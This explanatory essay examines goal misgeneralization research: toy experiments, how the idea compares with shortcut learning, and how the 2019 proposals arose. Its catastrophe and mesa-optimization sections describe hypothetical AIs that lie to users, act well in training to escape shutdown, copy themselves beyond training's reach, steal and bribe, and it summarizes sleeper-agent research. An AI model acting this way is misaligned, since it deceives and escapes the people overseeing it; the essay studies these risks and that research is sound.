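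Which remedies will work depends on whether a system has lost a skill or is misusing it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the world model would normally make the system more reliable, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, it lets the system pursue the wrong goal more competently.

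### Booking flights for Alice

An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the definition with an assistant that books flights and involves no deep learning. The assistant gives each flight a score:

θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

Here "night" is 1 if any part of the journey is at night and 0 otherwise. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice, and then books whichever flight scores highest. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so Alice prefers cheap daytime flights and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2], which treats a high price and a night flight as advantages. Both sets of weights put Alice's actual choice first on both occasions:

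| Occasion | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First, alternative | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First, alternative | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Second, alternative | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second, alternative | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

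Alice's choices imply four inequalities, one for each rejected flight. Two of them turn out to be the same, which leaves three:

θ_stops ≤ 3 × θ_cost

θ_stops ≤ θ_night − θ_cost

θ_stops ≤ θ_night + θ_cost

Each of Alice's choices only sets an upper limit on the weight for stops. Alice never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so a strong enough dislike of stops explains every choice, whatever Alice thinks about price and night flights. Suppose the next choice is between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Under Alice's weights, the day flight scores −4 and the night flight −12, so Alice would take the day flight. Under the learned weights, they score 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight. The assistant also picks the worst flight on the list in the paper's own test.

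In this example, the paper counts changing the three weights directly as quick tuning. The assistant is capable of the intended goal because someone could set the weights to [−1, −5, −3]. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, which would need a feature it doesn't have. The example shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without a neural network or a reward signal in training. It can't show that internal search is unnecessary, because the assistant compares options using an explicit score.

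### Monsters, shields and trees

Two of the main examples are small games in which the agent's own actions cause the distribution shift. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. A good player collects shields while monsters remain and then turns to apples.

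The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both work well in a short episode. In the longer test, the agents often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps almost eliminated the difference.

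Training gave the short-episode agents relevant information, since they earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But they scored well enough with the wrong preference that training did not remove it. DeepMind's paper places these agents in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and always preferring shields, so they are a less clear case of a definite wrong goal than the CoinRun agents.

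Tree Gridworld has no separate test, because the agent never stops learning and nobody resets the game. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops. If n trees are standing on the grid, which starts with ten, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

This comes to about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to leave trees alone when few are standing.

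The agent first moved at random and seldom chopped anything. As it improved, it chopped trees even when only one to three were left, and it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the game that the researchers ran at once. A long period with almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to spare the last few trees, and later to chop readily only when at least seven were standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back and the agent never recovered.

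To fit the tree-chopping example into their definition, DeepMind's researchers treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training and its next step as the test. Until the first trees ran out, chopping faster had always earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted its experience. A sceptic could reply that the agent hadn't yet learned what overcutting does, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than a wrong goal. The researchers list the agent's capability as chopping trees at a given speed, which includes the ability to slow down but not the knowledge of when to do so.

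*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post for Alignment Forum readers, also argues that continual learning is not a reliable safeguard, because a system might take an action that prevents further correction. Its example is an AI that starts a copy of itself on another server, where training can't reach it.

### Gopher asks "What's 6?"

Gopher is a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it a prompt containing ten example dialogues, in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + k − 8 by asking the user for each unknown value and then stating the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. This is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

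They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right questions. With no unknowns, it asked a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the answer 8. The prompt had mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and instructed the computer to give the value once it knew all the variables.

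DeepMind describes the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Both this rule and the intended one fit all ten examples. Gopher's arithmetic was less reliable than its questions, and every final answer is wrong in the paper's three sample dialogues with three unknowns, so the example shows competent questioning more clearly than competent calculation. It is also hard to tell from these dialogues whether the model valued questions or just copied the usual format of the conversation, although both count as the same goal under the behavioural definition.

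### Following a bad guide

Another example came from a different DeepMind project. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from a companion in a 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent earned 1 point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost 1 for each wrong one. The order changed between episodes, and with five spheres a random guess at the start had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, an expert bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the route and repeat it after the bot had gone.

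Shah, Varma and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points, scoring far worse than random movement would, but still steered skilfully around the obstacles. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they give as an example of capability misgeneralization.

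The agent had never earned a reward for following anyone, but its training included an extra task of predicting its companion's position, which encouraged it to pay attention to the companion. Bhoopchand and colleagues had themselves called the behaviour "objective misgeneralisation" and thought it unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They also found that the agent would repeat a companion's wrong route after the companion had left.

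This is the strongest of the new examples, because nobody designed the environment to produce the failure and the wrong goal is easy to state. It is less informative about how often such failures occur. In their forum post, the researchers said that Monster Gridworld had needed a good deal of adjustment. At first the agents ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The Gopher example worked immediately, but other ideas failed. In one, they guessed that a language model accustomed to summarizing news might invent facts when summarizing essays that had none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was too strange overall to count as competent pursuit of a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were deliberately constructed and so provide little evidence about how common the problem is.

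### The doubtful case of InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. DeepMind's researchers speculated that its training had included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the training data as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

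They presented this only as a possible example, because the ratings may have rewarded such answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, raters were told to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training. In the final evaluations, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If raters preferred the harmful answer in training, the model learned what they rewarded, and the failure is specification gaming.

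One of the InstructGPT authors guessed that raters had disagreed with each other about such answers. The test proposed in the forum post is whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming. The DeepMind authors expected such questions to become harder to settle as systems grow more complicated. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, included a similar case, about breaking into a neighbour's house, in a quiz for DeepMind's *AGI safety course workbook*, with "It depends" as one of the possible answers.

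The DeepMind paper's definition of goal misgeneralization can be difficult to apply because it requires correct feedback in training. The paper distinguishes the objective designers have in mind, the objective they use in training, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the last two. Researchers can check the training objective directly when it is a written reward function, as in a game, but when it comes from thousands of human judgements, they may not know how it rates a particular answer.

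### CoinRun again, and image classifiers

DeepMind's researchers also replicated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which Langosco and colleagues' agents lacked. The coin was always at the end in training, and the new agents also learned to run to the end. In the test, they earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, and the researchers concluded that the agents hit the coin only by chance. But such similar rewards don't rule out the small effect of seeing the coin that Langosco and colleagues had found.

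Next they varied the coin's position in training. Placing it at random within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the test levels. Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar effect after moving the coin in a small share of levels. Videos on the companion website for *Goal Misgeneralization* show an agent trained without this variety dodging obstacles, reaching the end and staying there until time runs out. The researchers say they picked these videos to illustrate the point, and they also provide a random selection.

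Appendix B.2 of the paper turns to the academic literature on spurious correlations. It states that the problem in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and gives four examples from earlier research:

| Images | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Detect smiles |
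| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow |

The appendix lists "image feature detection" as the capability for all four. This is much less specific than dodging monsters or navigating around obstacles, and it would apply to almost any working image classifier. Langosco and colleagues had been more cautious about separating capabilities from goals in supervised learning.

DeepMind's definition also excludes some classifiers that the appendix seems to include. A network that detects snow qualifies only if a little tuning would teach it to tell wolves from huskies. That is plausible, but the appendix reports no test of it. The face example, from research that claimed to predict criminality from photographs, probably doesn't qualify. The paper rejects that research and cites critics who suggest that the "non-criminals" in the data were smiling. If faces don't reveal who is a criminal,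 no amount of tuning could teach a classifier to identify criminals from photographs of them.

### From small failures to catastrophe

The argument about catastrophic risk begins with two imaginary, very intelligent and knowledgeable AI systems. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well in training because its designers might otherwise shut it down, which is essentially the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. Even a perfect scoring function can't distinguish the two, so training might produce either. The second would look for ways to escape human control.

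In a more ordinary story, an assistant arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than arrange what Alice wanted. When Alice later asks for a video call, it argues for a restaurant and falsely claims that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The DeepMind researchers note that training data always have many fixed features, like the absence of a pandemic or a world war, and a change in any of them might reveal a wrong goal.

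In the most extreme story, a company trains an AI to write pull requests, proposed changes to a program's code. The AI's actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts them. For a long time, the best way to achieve this is to write good code. Once the AI understands its own situation, it secretly copies itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The DeepMind researchers called the story "quite implausible" as written, but they knew of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

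Their experiments support only part of this argument. They show that capable systems can pursue an unintended goal after a distribution shift, but none of the systems hid its goal or planned around its training. The claim that training could produce the deceptive system rests on logic, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of it. If two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training process that can return any capable agent optimizing the first may return one that misgeneralizes. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which depends on inductive bias.

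DeepMind remained uncertain on this point in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* retells the pull-request story with a reward for the number of requests deployed, even if they contain subtle problems. The training feedback is now flawed too, so the story combines specification gaming with goal misgeneralization. The paper rates the path from goal misgeneralization to harmful long-term goals as between "very unlikely" and "plausible". DeepMind had seen examples of goal misgeneralization by then, but none that produced long-term goals.

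### Which remedies had evidence behind them

The 2022 paper tested only one remedy, more varied training data. It worked in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, where the researchers already knew which situations were missing. For the agent that followed a bad guide, Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training with a wider range of companions, but only as a hypothesis. *Goal Misgeneralization* expressed doubt that developers could anticipate every relevant kind of variety, since they often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

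Another proposal is to keep several functions that fit the training data and ask a person when their outputs differ. An assistant that kept both sets of flight weights would find that they favour different non-stop flights, and could ask Alice. But a system that requires all the functions to agree may ask too often, and the results of one that averages over them depend on how plausible it considered each function beforehand. A further proposal is to study inductive bias, so that developers could predict which goal a system will learn and perhaps change it.

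The remaining proposals address deception. No method can guarantee good behaviour in every possible situation, but a system that deceives people must contain the information that they would object to its actions. Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal computations, might find that information. People might also use other AI systems to help evaluate the system's behaviour, for example by rewarding AI systems for pointing out flaws in each other's actions. The paper reports no experiments on either approach, and it warns that using interpretability tools to select models might produce one that deceives the tools as well.

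## Is goal misgeneralization just shortcut learning in an agent?

DeepMind's researchers counted classifiers that detect snow or rulers as cases of goal misgeneralization. If they were right, the 2022 papers and the academic work on shortcuts use different names for the same failure. For most examples, the two accounts agree that the system failed because several rules fit the training data and it learned one that its designers did not want. They differ over how well the system must still perform for the failure to count. Only the theory of mesa-optimization adds a requirement about how the system works inside.

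### One maze, five descriptions

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem.

Geirhos and colleagues would say that "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" both work in the training mazes and in new mazes of the same kind. The test resembles what they call a cue conflict, in which two features point to different answers, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Colour was a shortcut only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines. If they wanted it to go to yellow things, an agent that went to the red line would have been using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also say that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution. White noise would not provide one for a classifier of photographs, and the yellow-gem maze doesn't have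 one either until someone states what the designers wanted.

Underspecification does not depend on what the designers want. The training mazes leave open whether colour or shape earns the reward, so agents trained with different random seeds may behave differently, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Langosco and colleagues also use the term "underspecification", and write that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such mazes if the training method's inductive bias doesn't match the intended behaviour.

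Pseudo-alignment, in the 2019 sense, applies only to a mesa-optimizer, which here would be a network that searches over options and scores them by an objective such as "reach something yellow". We can't tell from the agent's path to the gem whether its network does this.

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent must earn little reward and its path must look goal-directed. A direct walk to the gem looks goal-directed, but whether it earns little reward depends on how we extend the reward function to mazes without a yellow line. A coauthor of the paper later conceded on the forum that extending a reward function beyond the training data is questionable.

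DeepMind's definition also requires that a little tuning would get the agent to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents often detect objects through a single colour channel. In the green channel, a yellow gem is visible against a black background but a red line is not, so an agent that relies on that channel may go to the gem because it doesn't detect the line. That seems more like a missing skill than a wrong goal. Under DeepMind's definition, it would still be a wrong goal if brief retraining made the agent respond to red lines, but the original experiment did not test this.

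| Description | Depends on what the designers wanted? | Requires skill after the change? | Requires a particular inner mechanism? | Does the yellow-gem agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they wanted lines |
| Underspecification | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pseudo-alignment | Only through the base objective | No | Yes, a search guided by an objective | Unknown |
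| Goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues) | Yes, through the reward in the new mazes | Yes, its path must look goal-directed | No | Yes, if they wanted lines |
| Goal misgeneralization (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes, it must do some other task well and need little tuning for the intended one | No | Probably, if they wanted lines |

Other cases also fit one description better than the other. On the coloured digits, colour was a shortcut, but the data were not underspecified, because colour scored better than shape. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* attributes the failure to underspecified feedback, so the digits fit its account poorly. The paper's tree-chopping agent is an example of goal misgeneralization, but it has no clear place in the shortcut taxonomy, which sorts rules by their test results, because the agent learned continuously and had no held-out test data. The two categories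 overlap heavily, but neither contains the other.

### The case for one phenomenon

Alignment researchers explain goal misgeneralization in academic terms. Langosco and colleagues write that it and reliance on unreliable features in supervised learning are both "a form of competent misgeneralization". In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann attribute the known examples to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment. They treat "observational overfitting", the term Song and colleagues used in 2019, as another name for this.

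Inductive bias also has the same role in both accounts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then trained most of them to reach another. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, running 100 mazes per pair and recording which object it reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result but in line with earlier research on convolutional image classifiers. Image quality may be one reason for the reversal, since Brown and Young's agents received sharper images than Langosco and colleagues' agents, which often could not see the thin red line.

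Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Each feature has a salience, which determines how quickly training raises its value to the agent. In the simplest version, for an agent trained on one object from a neutral start, the value of a new object is a fraction of the trained object's value:

(sum of squared saliences of the features they share) / (sum of squared saliences of all the trained object's features)

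Suppose the salience of the cross shape is 2 and that of red is 1, and we train the agent on red crosses. A blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5, so the agent will usually choose the blue cross. If we swap the two saliences, it will usually choose the red ring. The training reward is the same in both cases, and only the inductive bias differs. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

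Brown and Young found that when the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature much less than it would have otherwise. They compare this to gradient starvation, in which dominant features suppress a neural network's learning of others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well. These parallels suggest that competition between features works in much the same way in agents and classifiers.

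Both fields also share a first remedy, training data in which the competing features don't always occur together, and it has similar limits in each. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger collections of images would remove shortcuts, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports goal misgeneralization in agents that trained on randomized levels. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that methods for learning invariant predictors, developed mainly for classifiers, might help an agent learn what causes its reward.

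### Does the competence condition exclude any classifier?

A classifier that labels every snowy picture "wolf" is very good at detecting snow. It competently does the wrong thing, much like an agent that dodges monsters but runs past the coin. The competence condition adds little to the definition of a shortcut if it excludes no classifiers, and if it excludes them all, goal misgeneralization happens only in systems that act.

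DeepMind's version of the condition does exclude some classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues' image networks, which misread most pictures that are heavily pixelated, would not qualify unless someone could name a non-trivial task that their wrong answers solved well. DeepMind's researchers applied the condition this way when they dropped the essay-summarizing language model mentioned in the discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*.

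The condition is much weaker when a shortcut is easy to name. A network that relies on snow, rulers or hospital markings will be good at detecting them, and that counts as doing another task well. Whether its error counts as goal misgeneralization then depends on how easily it could learn the intended task. Suppose two networks give identical labels to every photograph of a wolf or a husky. The first trained only on these photographs and may never have learned what a wolf looks like. The second trained first on a million pictures of many animals, and a few new examples would correct it. Under DeepMind's definition, only the second has misgeneralized its goal, although both have learned the same shortcut.

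DeepMind's definition can therefore distinguish classifiers by what they could quickly learn rather than by the mistakes they make. This distinction is useful to a developer, because a network that already has the right features should be easier to repair, but it is weak evidence that two networks have failed in different ways.

### The case for a difference

Agents can lose a skill and a goal separately. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests, most agents stayed skilful when a yellow gem competed with a red line, but some of the same agents lost much of their skill when the line was blue. A single performance score would not have shown the difference.

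Researchers can make a similar separation in classifiers. With cue-conflict pictures, they can count how often a network's answer follows the shape, the texture or neither. Wu and colleagues did something comparable when they moved their altered pixels onto pictures from other categories. But the separation is clearer in agents. A classifier gives only one answer per picture, which leaves little else to judge its skill by. An agent makes many moves on its way to an object, and its route around the walls is evidence of skill whichever object it reaches.

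Another argument is that pursuing the wrong goal competently can be worse than acting at random. The best example is DeepMind's agent that followed a bad guide. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1, but following the guide earned it large penalties. But classifiers can also do worse than chance, as the network that relied on colour to classify digits did when the correlation between colour and label was reversed.

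The consequences are different, though. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents. A classifier's mistake is a wrong label, and any harm depends on what people or other machines do with it. This is a good reason for safety researchers to study agents separately, but it doesn't show that agents learn wrong rules for a different reason.

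The strongest argument for a difference comes from Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's example of an agent that plans with two learned models. Its transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state, and its reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward. PlaNet (2018) works this way. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and shifts its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

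Suppose that such an agent's reward model gives a high score to yellow things, although the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. With a poor transition model, the agent will misjudge where corridors lead, wander about, and sometimes come across the line. With a better one, it will walk straight to the yellow gem almost every time. The agent then gets lost less often, but it also reaches the intended goal less often.

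This is a thought experiment, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say only that the improvement could increase goal misgeneralization. The agents in the 2022 video games did not plan with separate models, so those experiments can't test this claim.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents for which better knowledge helps with both failures. These agents propose a target state for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach it. A better estimate requires better knowledge of their own abilities, which makes them more capable. It also makes them less likely to favour problematic targets, which reduces goal misgeneralization.

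The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of bad target. An estimate of what is reachable can rule out a target behind a solid wall, but not the yellow gem, which the agent can reach easily and which is wrong only because the designers wanted something else. Better knowledge of the world therefore doesn't fix a goal that differs from what people want, though it helps when the goal rests on a factual mistake.

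Some forum writers add that experience tends to correct an agent's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. An agent that expects a door where there is a wall will bump into the wall and can learn from that, but nothing in the maze contradicts a preference for yellow. This argument depends on the agent learning from experience, and most of the agents in these experiments stopped learning after training. Even evidence of a mistake may not be enough, since the agent with the bad guide could observe its penalties and kept following the guide.

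### Is there a goal inside the system?

Neither of the 2022 definitions requires a system to contain a goal. "It wants the yellow thing" may just be a compact description of behaviour, in which case the difference between an agent with the wrong goal and a classifier with a shortcut is partly a matter of wording. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* proposes a stricter definition, under which a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The paper treats it as an open question how far existing systems without an explicit planning procedure do this.

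Mini and colleagues, supervised by Alexander Turner, looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. This 3.5-million-parameter network still reached the cheese in most new mazes but sometimes headed for the corner. Mini's team collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide.

They first tested whether the choice was predictable. A simple statistical model used the distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the path length from the decision square to the cheese. It predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers controlled for path length. This suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks close on the screen, even if the route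 to it is long.

Then they examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes from each image. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

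They could also often redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value, which made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

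Some of the edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there. For a similar edit based on the corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

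Mini and colleagues call what they found "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". Their experiments clearly show that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves, but it is less clear that this representation is a goal. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the channels may hold a perception that the rest of the network reacts to. A classifier that relies on snow presumably also has activations that respond to snow, and changing them would change its labels. To find a goal in Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's sense, researchers would also have to show that the network predicts the results of its moves and chooses between them, which these experiments did not test.

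Brown and Young's work approaches the question from behaviour. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses between objects A and B with probability

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is 2 points higher, for example, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the data and tested on the rest. In 89.73% of the test cases, they correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. Training didn't require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two objects. Agents also still valued features of their first goal after further training on a different one.

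This consistency makes it reasonable to say that these agents have preferences, and that "goal" is more than a convenient label for behaviour in one test. But the scores summarize behaviour. The model that predicts them has ten variables per agent, while each network has 4.8 million parameters, and Brown and Young did not look for those variables inside the networks. They also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training history. The single seed matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed can change an agent's preference.

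### Objections from the forum

Some Alignment Forum readers rejected goal misgeneralization as a category. One commented under *More examples of goal misgeneralization* that DeepMind's examples looked like capability failures. In this reader's view, the shield-collecting agent failed because it could not adapt when its environment changed, and the tree-chopping agent succeeded once it learned from its mistake. The reader also thought it awkward to attribute goals to a language model that asks "What's 6?", and saw the question as faulty pattern-matching.

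DeepMind's definition offers an answer to this objection for the shield-collecting agent. The agent could still collect apples and avoid monsters, and the same kind of agent did well after training on longer episodes. But the reader was counting the ability to adapt as a capability. If we also count the ability to work out what the designers wanted, almost any wrong goal becomes a missing capability. The classification therefore depends on which skills we choose to count, a problem forum readers had already raised in 2019 about Mikulik's two axes.

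Another reader concluded that systems seldom stay competent when they misgeneralize, and that the examples showed only that they sometimes can. A DeepMind researcher agreed that this was true of systems in 2022, but expected it to change as systems became more general.

Nate Soares of MIRI accepted the danger but objected to the name. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes two hypothetical AIs that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. One cares about making people happy, and once it is more capable, it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never cared about happiness. It acted kindly because of a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, and once the AI has more power, that balance no longer leads it to treat people well.

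Soares thinks these AIs need different remedies. For the AI that drugs people, developers must make its concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. They must get the AI with mixed desires to care about one particular concept at all. "Misgeneralization" describes this second AI especially badly, because it had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. Soares compares it to the primates that became human and invented condoms. They didn't misgeneralize genetic fitness, because they had never pursued it. Soares worries that people who merge the two problems will expect both to disappear as AI gets smarter. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people doesn't count as making them happy, but an AI can understand what people mean without caring about it.

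Langosco or a co-author replied that only the AI with mixed desires shows goal misgeneralization. If the reward was for making people happy, and the drugged people are happy, then the other AI still scores well and the reward was at fault. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on whether the drugged people really are happy, and compared the problem to a husky classifier that has learned to detect snow. A third defended the word "misgeneralization", arguing that programmers routinely say software did the wrong thing when it didn't do what they intended.

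Soares's distinction helps explain why the comparison with shortcuts works better for some agents than for others. The yellow-gem agent resembles a classifier with the wrong concept, since it responds to colour where its designers may have meant a shape. The cheese-seeking network is more like the AI with mixed desires. It is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, which led to the same place in training only because of where the cheese was. A classifier can have a similar problem if it combines shape and texture in proportions that work only on its training data.

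### What mesa-optimization adds

Langosco and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power even in the situations it was trained on. Neither shortcut learning nor goal misgeneralization covers such behaviour, since both describe failures that appear under distribution shift.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own objective later, also differs in where the correlation comes from. Grass and cows appear together in photographs whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them, whereas a deceptive system creates the correlation between its goal and high reward by deciding to score well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that almost any sufficiently far-reaching goal could then persist through training, even one unrelated to the task.

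A network that relies on grass fails when the grass is missing, but other changes to the picture may not affect it. A deceptive system could misbehave as soon as it detects that training is over, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that even a very small detectable difference between training and deployment could be enough. More varied training data would then be much less useful, because the system would behave well on the new examples too.

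The evidence for these additional claims is mostly indirect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes work from 2023 in which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues analysed transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found a simple optimization process with its own internal objective. This shows that training can produce an internal optimizer, but not that its objective will be wrong. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained large language models to behave well in training and badly once the date indicated they were in use. The bad behaviour often survived later safety training. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but the researchers put it there, so we can't conclude that ordinary training would produce it.

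## Where did the 2022 papers get their ideas?

We can trace most parts of Langosco and colleagues' conference paper to a particular person, using its closing note on who proposed what, an earlier version of the paper, and comments on the Alignment Forum. Forum writers had described two of the four game experiments by the end of September 2019. The CoinRun experiment was the team's own idea, and the formal definition came from academic work. DeepMind's paper is closely connected to the same discussions, because its joint first author, Rohin Shah, had taken part in them since 2019.

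### Two experiments proposed in 2019

A few months after "Risks from Learned Optimization", Evan Hubinger published a list of possible experiments, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. One was to look for a model that learns a proxy and, in new situations, pursues it competently but does badly on the true reward. Hubinger thought a clear example could help in "making the case for inner alignment being a real issue".

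Hubinger soon developed this into a detailed proposal in a second forum post, which Langosco and colleagues credit for their cheese maze. Hubinger wrote the post for people who knew machine learning but had not read all of "Risks from Learned Optimization", and offered to help anyone who wanted to run the experiment. According to the post, inner alignment fails "when your capabilities generalize but your objective does not". The 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization in much the same way.

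Hubinger proposed training an agent to reach the end of a maze, where there is always a green arrow. The researchers would then put the agent in a larger maze and move the arrow away from the end. The agent might get lost, find the end, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. The last outcome would be the failure Hubinger wanted to demonstrate.

Langosco and colleagues reversed the roles of place and object. Hubinger's agent was supposed to reach a place, with a visible marker as the misleading proxy, while the agent in the cheese maze was supposed to reach a visible object, with the object's usual place as the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also used a ready-made maze game from the Procgen suite, so they didn't have to build an environment. Hubinger had expected finding a suitable one to be a large part of the work.

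Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests on the forum a few days after Hubinger's detailed post. His agent would train with many chests and few keys, then be tested with many keys and few chests. He compared this to human appetite, since people evolved when calories were scarce and still crave them now that food is plentiful.

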